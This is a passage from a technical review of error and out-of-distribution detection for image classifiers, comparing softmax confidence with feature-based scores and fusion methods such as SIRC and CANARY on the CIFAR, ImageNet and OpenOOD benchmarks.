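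Kalita and Singh's consistency score did better on noisy images than on clean ones. Under noise it beat the logit margin, and the gain was largest where the maximum softmax probability was most overconfident. However, the gain didn't extend to types of shift missing from the data used to fit the detector.

Deliberate attacks produced the clearest failure of softmax confidence. Like ordinary covariate shift, an attack changes the image but not its correct class. For attacks that changed brightness values by at most 2 on the 255-step scale, the consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83. The MSP's AUROC was 0.37 because the network tended to be more confident on the attacked images. Capelli and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested their multi-layer score on such attacks. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it, but Kalita and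 Singh report that such attacks succeed much less often.

### OOD inputs close to the known classes

Researchers call OOD images "near" when they resemble the training classes and "far" when they don't, but they disagree about which datasets belong in each group. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues count TinyImageNet photographs as far. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count them as near because, like CIFAR-10 images, they show distinct objects. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that similarity is hard to judge, so Zhang and colleagues put the datasets that detectors found hardest in the near group. Near-OOD scores on ImageNet are low partly because the datasets were chosen this way.

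*OpenOOD* is a shared benchmark with fixed networks and datasets. Zhang and colleagues removed OOD images that showed known classes and kept separate OOD images for tuning each method. The tuning images give a small advantage to methods with adjustable settings over the MSP, which has nothing to tune. This advantage may not hold in practice, because a real user may have no OOD examples.

The table shows the AUROC for near-OOD images. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 results are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet results come from one ResNet-50. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. ASH removes many of an image's activations in a late layer and adjusts the rest before computing the energy, so it counts as a feature-based check.

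| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.833 | 0.760 |
| MSP after temperature scaling | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.771 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.825 | 0.759 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.619 | 0.554 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.826 | 0.770 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.816 | 0.711 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.787 | 0.721 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.782 |

A feature-based check led on CIFAR-10, where the nearest-neighbour distance beat the MSP by 0.026. On ImageNet-200, the temperature-scaled MSP beat every feature-based check in the table. On ImageNet, ASH beat the temperature-scaled MSP by only 0.011. ASH was also the worst of the eight scores on CIFAR-10, so choosing it safely would have required testing it on the network in question. On CIFAR-100, the relative Mahalanobis distance matched the MSP at 0.80, while the plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.59.

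How a network learned its features can matter more than which score is used. AugMix is a training method that mixes several distorted versions of each image. On a ResNet-50 trained this way, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose from 0.760 to 0.775 for the MSP and from 0.782 to 0.822 for ASH. Better features improved both scores, but ASH, the check that uses those features, improved more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images teach a network to rely less on accidental patterns, which unfamiliar images may also contain.

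Features were somewhat more useful with the transformer in Jaeger and colleagues' study. When CIFAR-10 images served as the new classes for CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance did better than the MSP, with an AURC (multiplied by 1,000) of 219 against 238. It also did better with some digits held out of SVHN, at 124 against 147, but much worse with animals held out of iWildCam, at 360 against 267. These values are far higher than those for familiar images because the classifier gets every new-class image wrong, whichever score is used.

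More recent work strengthens the case for feature checks on ImageNet, but not in every setting. Averaged over Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers, both the normalised and the plain Mahalanobis distance beat the MSP on NINCO, one of the two near-OOD datasets in *OpenOOD*, although the plain distance did so badly on the single ResNet-50 there. On a small CIFAR-100 network, the MSP kept its slight lead over CORE. Users therefore have good reason to try a distance check for this purpose on a large pretrained ImageNet classifier, but less reason to try one on a small network.

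### OOD inputs far from the known classes

On far-OOD images, features have a more dependable advantage. For the CIFAR networks, Zhang and colleagues used digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For the ImageNet networks, they used plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, and a varied collection of photographs called OpenImage-O. The AUROC values were:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
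|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.778 | 0.901 | 0.852 |
| MSP after temperature scaling | 0.910 | 0.787 | 0.908 | 0.876 |
| Energy | 0.912 | 0.798 | 0.909 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.897 | 0.694 | 0.747 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.922 | 0.829 | 0.881 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.930 | 0.824 | 0.932 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.935 | 0.817 | 0.913 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.785 | 0.806 | 0.939 | 0.957 |

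The best feature-based score beat the MSP on all four datasets, by 0.03 to 0.11. That range overstates the advantage of features, because the best score differs between datasets and a user has to choose one before seeing the results. Using the same score on every dataset gives a fairer comparison. The nearest-neighbour distance beat the MSP on all four by 0.02 to 0.05, and ViM did so by 0.01 to 0.07.

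Some of the improvement doesn't require internal features. On ImageNet, the energy score raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.895 using only the logits, which is more than 40% of the gain from the MSP to ASH. Someone with access to the logits but not the internal layers can use the energy score as an easy first check for far-OOD inputs, but it is usually worse than the MSP at detecting ordinary errors.

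Jaeger and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent advantage for features. On the transformer, the Mahalanobis distance did better than the MSP in five of seven far-OOD tests. With TinyImageNet photographs as the OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, for example, its AURC was 222 and the MSP's was 255, again multiplied by 1,000. The MSP did slightly better in the other two tests, which used house numbers as the OOD inputs for the two CIFAR networks. The maximum logit did better still in both, so the best choice there was a score from the output layer.

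The network's design affects which feature-based check works. ASH was the strongest check on the ResNet-50, but Zhang and colleagues found that it did far worse on two transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better on the transformers than on the ResNet-50. They suspect that most of these methods suit convolutional networks because researchers developed them on such networks. ASH's results on the ResNet-50 are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a transformer.

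Changing the training can also help more than adding a check. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with LogitNorm had a far-OOD AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.935 for the best add-on check on an ordinary network. LogitNorm stops a network from raising its confidence simply by making the logits larger. But on ImageNet, add-on checks on an ordinarily trained network gave the best results. Zhang and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a large network that learns from images without labels. With only a new final layer trained on ImageNet, it beat an ImageNet-trained network of the same type at both near-OOD and far-OOD detection, using only the MSP and the maximum logit as scores.

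The results for CORE and the normalised Mahalanobis distance confirm the direction of the *OpenOOD* results and make the poor performance of the plain Mahalanobis distance less relevant to someone choosing a check now.

### Whether an alarm should mean "unfamiliar" or "wrong"

The best check depends on what counts as a success, and researchers disagree about that. Zhang and colleagues want a detector to decide whether an image's true class is one that the network knows. They define OOD data as consisting almost entirely of input-label pairs that practically never occur in the training distribution, such as a car image labeled "car" when the training set contains only animals. Under this definition, the detector's success doesn't depend on whether the network classifies a known animal correctly.

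*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should reject wrong predictions, whatever kind of input causes them. It calls inputs that cause wrong predictions "out of model scope". *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same aim and points out that even the training set usually contains images the classifier gets wrong.

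Suppose a hospital tests two alarms on 1,000 scans, including 200 from a new scanner, and all the scans show known conditions. The numbers are invented but follow the pattern in the benchmarks.

| Scans | Number | Flagged by distance check | Flagged by softmax check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scanner, right prediction | 760 | 20 | 60 |
| Usual scanner, wrong prediction | 40 | 4 | 28 |
| New scanner, right prediction | 150 | 140 | 20 |
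| New scanner, wrong prediction | 50 | 46 | 36 |

If images from the new scanner count as out-of-distribution (OOD), the distance check is better at detecting OOD images, but the softmax check is better at detecting wrong predictions. The distance check flags 186 of the 200 images from the new scanner (93%) and 3% of the other images, while the softmax check flags 28% and 11%. Of the 90 wrong predictions, the distance check flags 50 (56%) and the softmax check flags 71%. The distance check also flags 18% of the right predictions, compared with 9% for the softmax check. If doctors review every flagged scan, the error rate among the remaining scans is 5.1% with the distance check and 3.0% with the softmax check.

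Now suppose the 200 unusual scans all show a disease outside the network's list of classes, and each check flags as many of them as before. Every prediction on those scans is wrong, so the total number of errors rises to 240. The distance check flags 190 of those errors, or 79%, and the softmax check flags 84, or 35%. The distance check is now much better by either standard, even though neither check's alarms have changed.

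The two sides disagree only about images of known classes that the network misclassifies, which a pure OOD detector should accept and an error monitor should reject. Both sides want to accept a correct prediction on a blurred image and reject an object from a new class. Zhang and colleagues object to detectors that reject a picture of a dog because it is unusual, since a person would still call it a dog.

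This difference affects how to read one of the results in *OpenOOD*. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected photographs of known classes to the ImageNet test set and counted them all as familiar. The near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 0.10, and neither family of checks performed well. The AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 for the MSP and from 0.738 to 0.612 for SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

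But the network classified only 54% of this enlarged set correctly. The benchmark penalises low scores on the other 46%, although a system that acts on the predictions would benefit from rejecting those images. Part of the MSP's fall may therefore come from giving low scores to misclassified images. The AUROC alone can't show how large that part is, but separate results for correct and incorrect predictions would.

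Guérin and colleagues report that, in their experiments, very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by OOD detection doesn't identify the one that detects errors best. They also found that removing erroneous examples from the training data produced better monitors.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful in its own right. A research team looking for new species wants to find images of unknown animals, and a list of the classifier's mistakes would be a poor substitute. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an outlier label is appropriate in anomaly detection when there is no classifier to monitor. The right response to an alarm can also depend on its cause, since a more accurate network helps only if the correct class is one it can predict.

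Jaeger and colleagues test for new classes without rewarding a check for accepting ordinary mistakes. They leave misclassified familiar images out of that test and measure how well a score separates new-class images from correct predictions. They count the omitted mistakes in the test on familiar images instead. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor on every kind of threat that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may detect errors from one cause and miss those from another. The hospital would then report separate results for the usual scanner, the new scanner and the unlisted disease, and weight them by how often each is likely to occur.

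## Combining softmax confidence with internal features

Softmax scores and feature-based checks are good at detecting different failures, so combining them may provide both advantages. But each score must be given a weight, and with poor weights the combination can rank predictions worse than the softmax score does alone.

### A fusion that made the ranking worse

Gogulapati combined the MSP and the entropy with a distance in feature space, using the CIFAR-10 network from the earlier examples. The distance is how far a new image's features lie from the centre of the predicted class. To find the class centres, Gogulapati took 931 correctly classified images that were not used to train the network, rescaled each of the 512 penultimate features to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on these images, and averaged the features within each class. Gogulapati then fitted a logistic regression,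 which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, to predict the network's errors from these three measures. The regression was fitted on another 1,000 images, 76 of them misclassified.

On its own, the distance had an AUROC of 0.822, so it did contain information about errors. The MSP and the entropy together reached 0.924. Adding the distance lowered this to 0.881 and raised the AURC by 59%. Most of the damage was among the predictions that ranked highest:

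| Predictions accepted, out of 10,000 | Errors accepted using entropy | Errors accepted using all three signals |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 34 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 111 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 171 |
| 9,000 | 281 | 286 |

The fused score's poorer ranking also made it harder to prove, with an upper bound from calibration data, that at most 5% of accepted predictions were wrong. With 1,000 calibration images, the best certified rule accepted 85% of test images using entropy and 81% using the fused score. With 500 calibration images, the figures were 81% and 68%. With 250, an entropy rule could still be certified and accepted 71% of test images, but no fused-score rule could be certified.

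The result for 250 images is partly due to luck. After the correction for testing many rules, a rule that accepts about 70% of those images can pass only if it makes no errors on the images it accepts. At 70% coverage, the test error rate was 0.6% for entropy and 1.6% for the fused score, so a sample of this size would contain no errors about a third of the time for entropy and about 6% of the time for the fused score. With another calibration set, entropy could easily have had no certified rule either.

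Gogulapati suggests reasons for the failure but did not test them. The distance may largely repeat the information in the softmax scores, although its rank correlation with them was only 0.39. It is also crude, because it ignores the correlations between features that the Mahalanobis distance takes into account.

The third possible reason is how the regression combines the scores. It fits error probabilities rather than the order of the predictions, and adding the distance slightly improved the calibration of those probabilities. On the images used for fitting, the MSP had a standard deviation of 0.074. MSPs of 0.99 and 0.9999 therefore differ by only 0.13 standard deviations, even though that gap may be a strong sign of which prediction is safer. An ordinary difference in distance can outweigh it. This would explain why the fused score did so badly among the most confident predictions and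 almost caught up at 90% coverage.

The drop in AUROC has a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049, so it is too large to attribute to the choice of test images. But the experiment covers only one dataset, one training run and one simple distance. It includes no shifted images or unfamiliar objects, the inputs where a distance helps most.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) for systems that must reject both OOD images and familiar images they misclassify. Ray and Srivastava report that SIRC adds information to a softmax score to separate OOD inputs more clearly from correct predictions, and that it matched or beat the MSP across various OOD datasets and networks.

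The added information is a single number computed from the features. One version uses the L1 norm, the sum of the features' absolute values. Unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker features, so a small sum suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The other version, like ViM, uses the length of the part of the features outside their main subspace, and a large value suggests an unfamiliar image.

Neither number depends on which class the network predicted. If a network mistakes a dog for a cat, the features may be ordinary for a dog, so a check for unusual features in general can miss the mistake. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) proposes a method, CANARY, that instead measures how unusual the features are for the predicted class.

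### How CANARY works

CANARY leaves the network unchanged. It needs the training images and a labelled validation set, but no examples of shifted or OOD images.

1. Collect the penultimate features of the training images that the network classifies correctly. Find the directions in which they vary most, usually 512 of them, and remove those directions from every feature vector. With $\mu$ as the mean of the features and the removed directions as the columns of $V$, the residual is
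$$r = (I - VV^\top)(h-\mu)$$
2. For a new image, measure the distance $d$ from its residual to the 100th nearest stored residual in the predicted class.
3. Convert both signals to percentiles. For the distance, $s_r$ is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. For the MSP, $s_m$ is the share with an MSP no higher than the new image's.
4. Combine the percentiles with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:
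$$S = w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

A higher $S$ means more confidence in the prediction. Suppose image A has an MSP at the 20th percentile and an ordinary residual, so $s_m$ is 0.2 and $s_r$ is 0.5. Image B has a median MSP but a very unusual residual, so $s_m$ is 0.5 and $s_r$ is 0.001. With $w = 0.95$, A scores −1.56 and B scores −1.00, so B's prediction appears more reliable. With $w = 0.70$, A scores −1.33 and B scores −2.56, and the order reverses.

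Percentiles avoid the crowding in Gogulapati's fusion because two MSPs close to 1 can still have very different ranks. But an image whose distance exceeds every validation distance gets a percentile of 0, which has no finite logarithm. A program therefore needs to replace 0 with a small positive number, a step the published formula omits.

To choose the weight, Shin and Kim split the validation set in half, found the value with the highest AUROC for detecting errors on one half, and checked it on the other. They repeated this with five random splits. The best weight for the MSP ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 on their main networks.

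For the ViT-B/16 transformer, CANARY's stored residuals take up about 0.6 GB. Scoring an image adds about 0.05 ms on a consumer graphics card, which makes CANARY far faster than SelfChecker. CANARY needs more memory on networks with more features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features, so removing 512 directions leaves residuals with six times as many dimensions as the transformer's.

### The comparison with 19 other scores

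Shin and Kim tested CANARY and 19 other scores on five ImageNet networks. They ran each network on 77 sets of shifted images: 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, ImageNet-A (natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) and ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions). All the images show classes that the networks were trained on, so the task is misclassification detection under covariate shift.

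CANARY's e-AURC was at least as good as the MSP's in 382 of the 385 conditions, and it was the best of the 20 scores in 308. On AUROC, it matched or beat the MSP in 379 conditions, and its largest loss was 0.0002. The table gives averages over the 77 sets, with e-AURC multiplied by 1,000:

| Network | Weight on MSP | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: SIRC with residual length | AUROC: CANARY | e-AURC: MSP | e-AURC: CANARY |
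|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8471 | 0.8545 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8407 | 0.8401 | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8533 | 0.8576 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8316 | 0.8377 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8317 | 0.8406 | 87.5 | 78.0 |

CANARY improves slightly on the MSP. Its e-AURC was less than 1% lower on the ViT-B/16 and 11% lower on the EfficientNet. Trust Score, which also compares an image with training examples of the predicted class, had AUROCs of 0.8262 and 0.8073 on those two networks when used alone. Most of CANARY's performance therefore comes from the MSP rather than the residual.

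The correction helps most on renditions, and it raised the EfficientNet's AUROC on ImageNet-R from 0.813 to 0.841. On ImageNet-A, the ResNet-50's AUROC went from 0.554 to 0.556, both close to guessing. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an error when the image's features look entirely typical of the wrong class.

The count of 382 out of 385 is weaker evidence than it seems. In 375 of the conditions, the images are corrupted copies of the same photographs, so the results tend to rise and fall together. Those photographs are also the validation images used to choose the weight, although choosing one number leaves little room for overfitting. A weight of 0.95 also keeps the score close to the MSP, which limits both losses and gains.

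SIRC performs poorly partly because it is designed to reject unfamiliar objects as well as errors, and this comparison contains no unfamiliar objects. Shin and Kim found that the residual version did better than the L1 version on all five networks. On DINOv2, the L1 version had the highest AUROC of all the scores, at 0.8550, compared with 0.8538 for CANARY and 0.8519 for the MSP.

Other scores also beat CANARY in some settings. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, fDBD, which measures the features' distance from the boundaries between classes, had an AUROC of 0.801 on a ResNet-18, compared with 0.796 for CANARY and 0.792 for the MSP. On ObjectNet, a separate set of photos of everyday objects, the relative Mahalanobis distance beat both CANARY and the MSP on two of the five networks. But neither was dependable. In their worst ImageNet conditions, fDBD fell 0.066 below the MSP and the relative Mahalanobis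 distance fell 0.438 below it.

Some of those failures look suspicious. On ImageNet-R, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.353 with the ViT-B/16, so wrong predictions usually lay closer to the training data than right ones. On ObjectNet, its AUROC with the same network was 0.800. Shin and Kim don't explain the difference, which could equally come from some property of the images or from a fault in the evaluation of this baseline.

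### Where the gain comes from

Shin and Kim found that CANARY helps most where the MSP is weakest, a pattern they call the headroom law. Across nine ImageNet networks, CANARY's gain grew fairly steadily as the MSP's AUROC on ordinary validation images fell. They also compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning. CANARY's gain under shift was 0.0008 for the version whose MSP had an AUROC of 0.878 on ordinary images, and 0.0042 for the version whose MSP had an AUROC of 0.865.

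They conclude from this pair that the quality of the MSP drives the gain. But fine-tuning changes the features as well as the MSP, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The pattern is still useful in practice, because anyone with labelled validation images can measure the MSP's AUROC before building the rest of CANARY.

Tuning the temperature for ranking, as Cattelan and Silva did, takes less computation and might work in the same places. Shin and Kim tuned CANARY's weight on labelled validation images, but none of their 19 baselines is an MSP with a temperature tuned on the same images. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of CANARY's gain on the EfficientNet requires internal features.

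### Does the MSP already contain the class geometry?

The main idea behind CANARY is that most distances in feature space add little information to the MSP. Training arranges the features so that the final layer can separate the classes, and a distance to the predicted class largely measures the same separation as the MSP. Shin and Kim call this conditional redundancy.

On the ViT-B/16, residual distances to the predicted class, used alone, had an AUROC 0.056 higher than residual distances to the training data as a whole. After fusion with the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the advantage was only about 0.002 on every network. This suggests that the class comparison contains little information that the MSP lacks, since otherwise more of the advantage should have survived.

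The remaining 0.002 is still not negligible compared with total gains of 0.0008 to 0.0088. On ImageNet-A, the class-specific version improved results on every network, but the version without classes did worse than the MSP alone on the ViT-B/16.

The evidence for removing the main subspace is weaker. Shin and Kim argue that a check avoids redundancy only by discarding the directions in that subspace. But when they removed between none and 90% of the directions, CANARY's average AUROC changed by at most 0.0021. On Swin-B, where the total gain was 0.0079, removing up to 512 directions changed it by less than 0.001. Distances in the full feature space thus work almost as well once the MSP is part of the score. Shin and Kim infer that the fusion ignores the redundant part, which is plausible, but this also makes the method's first step mostly optional.

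The fusion rule may matter more than the details of the distance. Shin and Kim also tested a score from kernel PCA, which measures how poorly an image's features fit the main directions of the training data. One published rule converts this score to a percentile and multiplies it by the MSP. On the ViT-B/16, that rule gave an AUROC of 0.752. CANARY's weighted rule, applied to the same two signals, gave 0.849, much closer to the 0.854 of the MSP alone. This fits Gogulapati's suspicion that the way of combining the signals was partly responsible for the poor results, although the networks and distances were different.

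Even with the weighted rule, combining the MSP with kernel PCA gave worse results than the MSP alone in six of eight tests. A more likely cause than redundancy is that the relation between the kernel PCA signal and the errors changed under shift, so a weight chosen on ordinary images no longer suited the shifted ones. A signal that only repeated the MSP would have left the ranking roughly as it was.

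### The argument about a single direction

Shin and Kim also give a geometric reason why the MSP needs help. If the features change by a small amount $\delta$, a smooth score $s$ changes by approximately

$$s(h+\delta) - s(h) \approx \nabla s(h)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla s(h)$ is a single vector, so a small change in $h$ at right angles to it has no first-order effect on the MSP. The ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so there are 767 independent directions of this kind. Shin and Kim describe this insensitivity as a structural blind spot.

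The same calculation applies to every smooth single-number score, including the energy, a Mahalanobis distance and, wherever it is smooth, CANARY's own score. It would even apply to a perfect score equal to the true probability that the prediction is right. Turning 768 numbers into one always leaves 767 directions in which the score doesn't change to first order, which is harmless if those directions are irrelevant to whether the prediction is right. Shin and Kim accept that the argument is local and that only experiments can show which directions matter, so the case for CANARY depends on its experimental results.

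A real loss of information happens when the logits themselves can't respond to a direction, as in Gogulapati's network, where ten logits summarise 512 features. The ViT-B/16 has 1,000 logits for 768 features. If its weight matrix $W$ has full rank, the features can be calculated exactly from the logits:

$$h = (W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top(z-b)$$

Someone with the logits and the final layer's weights could then compute CANARY's residual without access to the features. On such a network, any information CANARY adds to the MSP is already in the logits, but the MSP doesn't use it. The ResNet-50 has more features than classes, so its logits lose some of the information in the features.

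### When a second signal adds information

Kalita and Singh give a general condition for a second signal to be useless, which they apply to their consistency score. Its two parts are label stability, which is how often the predicted label survives the six changes to the image, and how little the confidence moves. If $z$ stands for the logits of the original image and $A$ for the additional signal, the signal is redundant when

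$$P(\text{right}\mid z, A) = P(\text{right}\mid z)$$

A check on internal features can have a good AUROC on its own and still add nothing to the logits, because its AUROC doesn't measure how well it separates right from wrong predictions that have the same logits. Suppose 100 predictions have the same logits, and 20 of them are wrong. If the check flags 10% of the right predictions and 10% of the wrong ones, it flags eight right and two wrong. The error rate among flagged predictions is still 20%, so the flag adds no information. If it flags 10% of the right predictions and half of the wrong ones, 10 of the 18 flagged predictions are wrong, and the flag is useful.

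The condition compares the second signal with the best possible use of all the logits. The MSP is only one way to use them, so a signal that adds nothing to the best use could still help when combined with the MSP.

On ordinary images, consistency was nearly redundant. When Kalita and Singh added the two parts of the consistency score to a logistic regression on the MSP and the logit margin, the AUROC fell by 0.001. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.9, where another check would be most useful, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508. The full consistency score reached 0.692, below the logit margin's 0.773.

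Averaging the predictions over slightly altered copies of an image worked better than measuring how much the predictions disagreed. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over flipped and shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the MSP and 0.904 for the consistency score. In a separate test with 13 networks, though, averaging only matched the MSP.

Consistency is more useful when noise has made the MSP overconfident. Across 19 kinds of corruption, adding it to softmax scores tended to help more when overconfidence was greater (rank correlation 0.88). Blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise, so if the prediction changes, the noise probably caused the original prediction. A score based on blurring alone detected errors on noisy images with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the logit margin.

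But the fitted combination needed labelled examples of similar noise:

| Images used to fit the combination | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Other corruptions, without any noise | 0.002 |
| Ordinary images only | 0.009 |

When Kalita and Singh fitted a combination on other families of corruption and applied it to blurred images, the AUROC fell by 0.046. CANARY's weight came from ordinary images but still caused almost no losses under shift. This may be because CANARY has only one weight to fit and relies mostly on the MSP, but the two studies also used different signals and images.

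Using internal features made the consistency check much better at detecting deliberate attacks. Kalita and Singh applied the same six changes to each image and measured how far its penultimate-layer features moved. This movement separated clean from attacked images with AUROCs of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.89 for attacks that changed brightness by at most 2, 4 and 8 on the 255-step scale. The consistency score, which uses only the outputs, had an AUROC that fell from 0.83 to 0.73 as the attacks grew stronger. These attacks did not try to evade the check, and Kalita and Singh didn't report how well feature movement detects attacks that do.

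Some errors are stable as well as confident. In the retinal scans that Kalita and Singh used, drusen (deposits under the retina) made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. The networks rarely predicted this class, and their wrong predictions on drusen images were as stable as their other predictions. Adjusting the logits to the test set's class proportions raised the share of drusen that the networks recognised from 14% to 53%. This adjustment needed no second reliability score, but it required knowing the new proportions. Estimating them without labels helped less.
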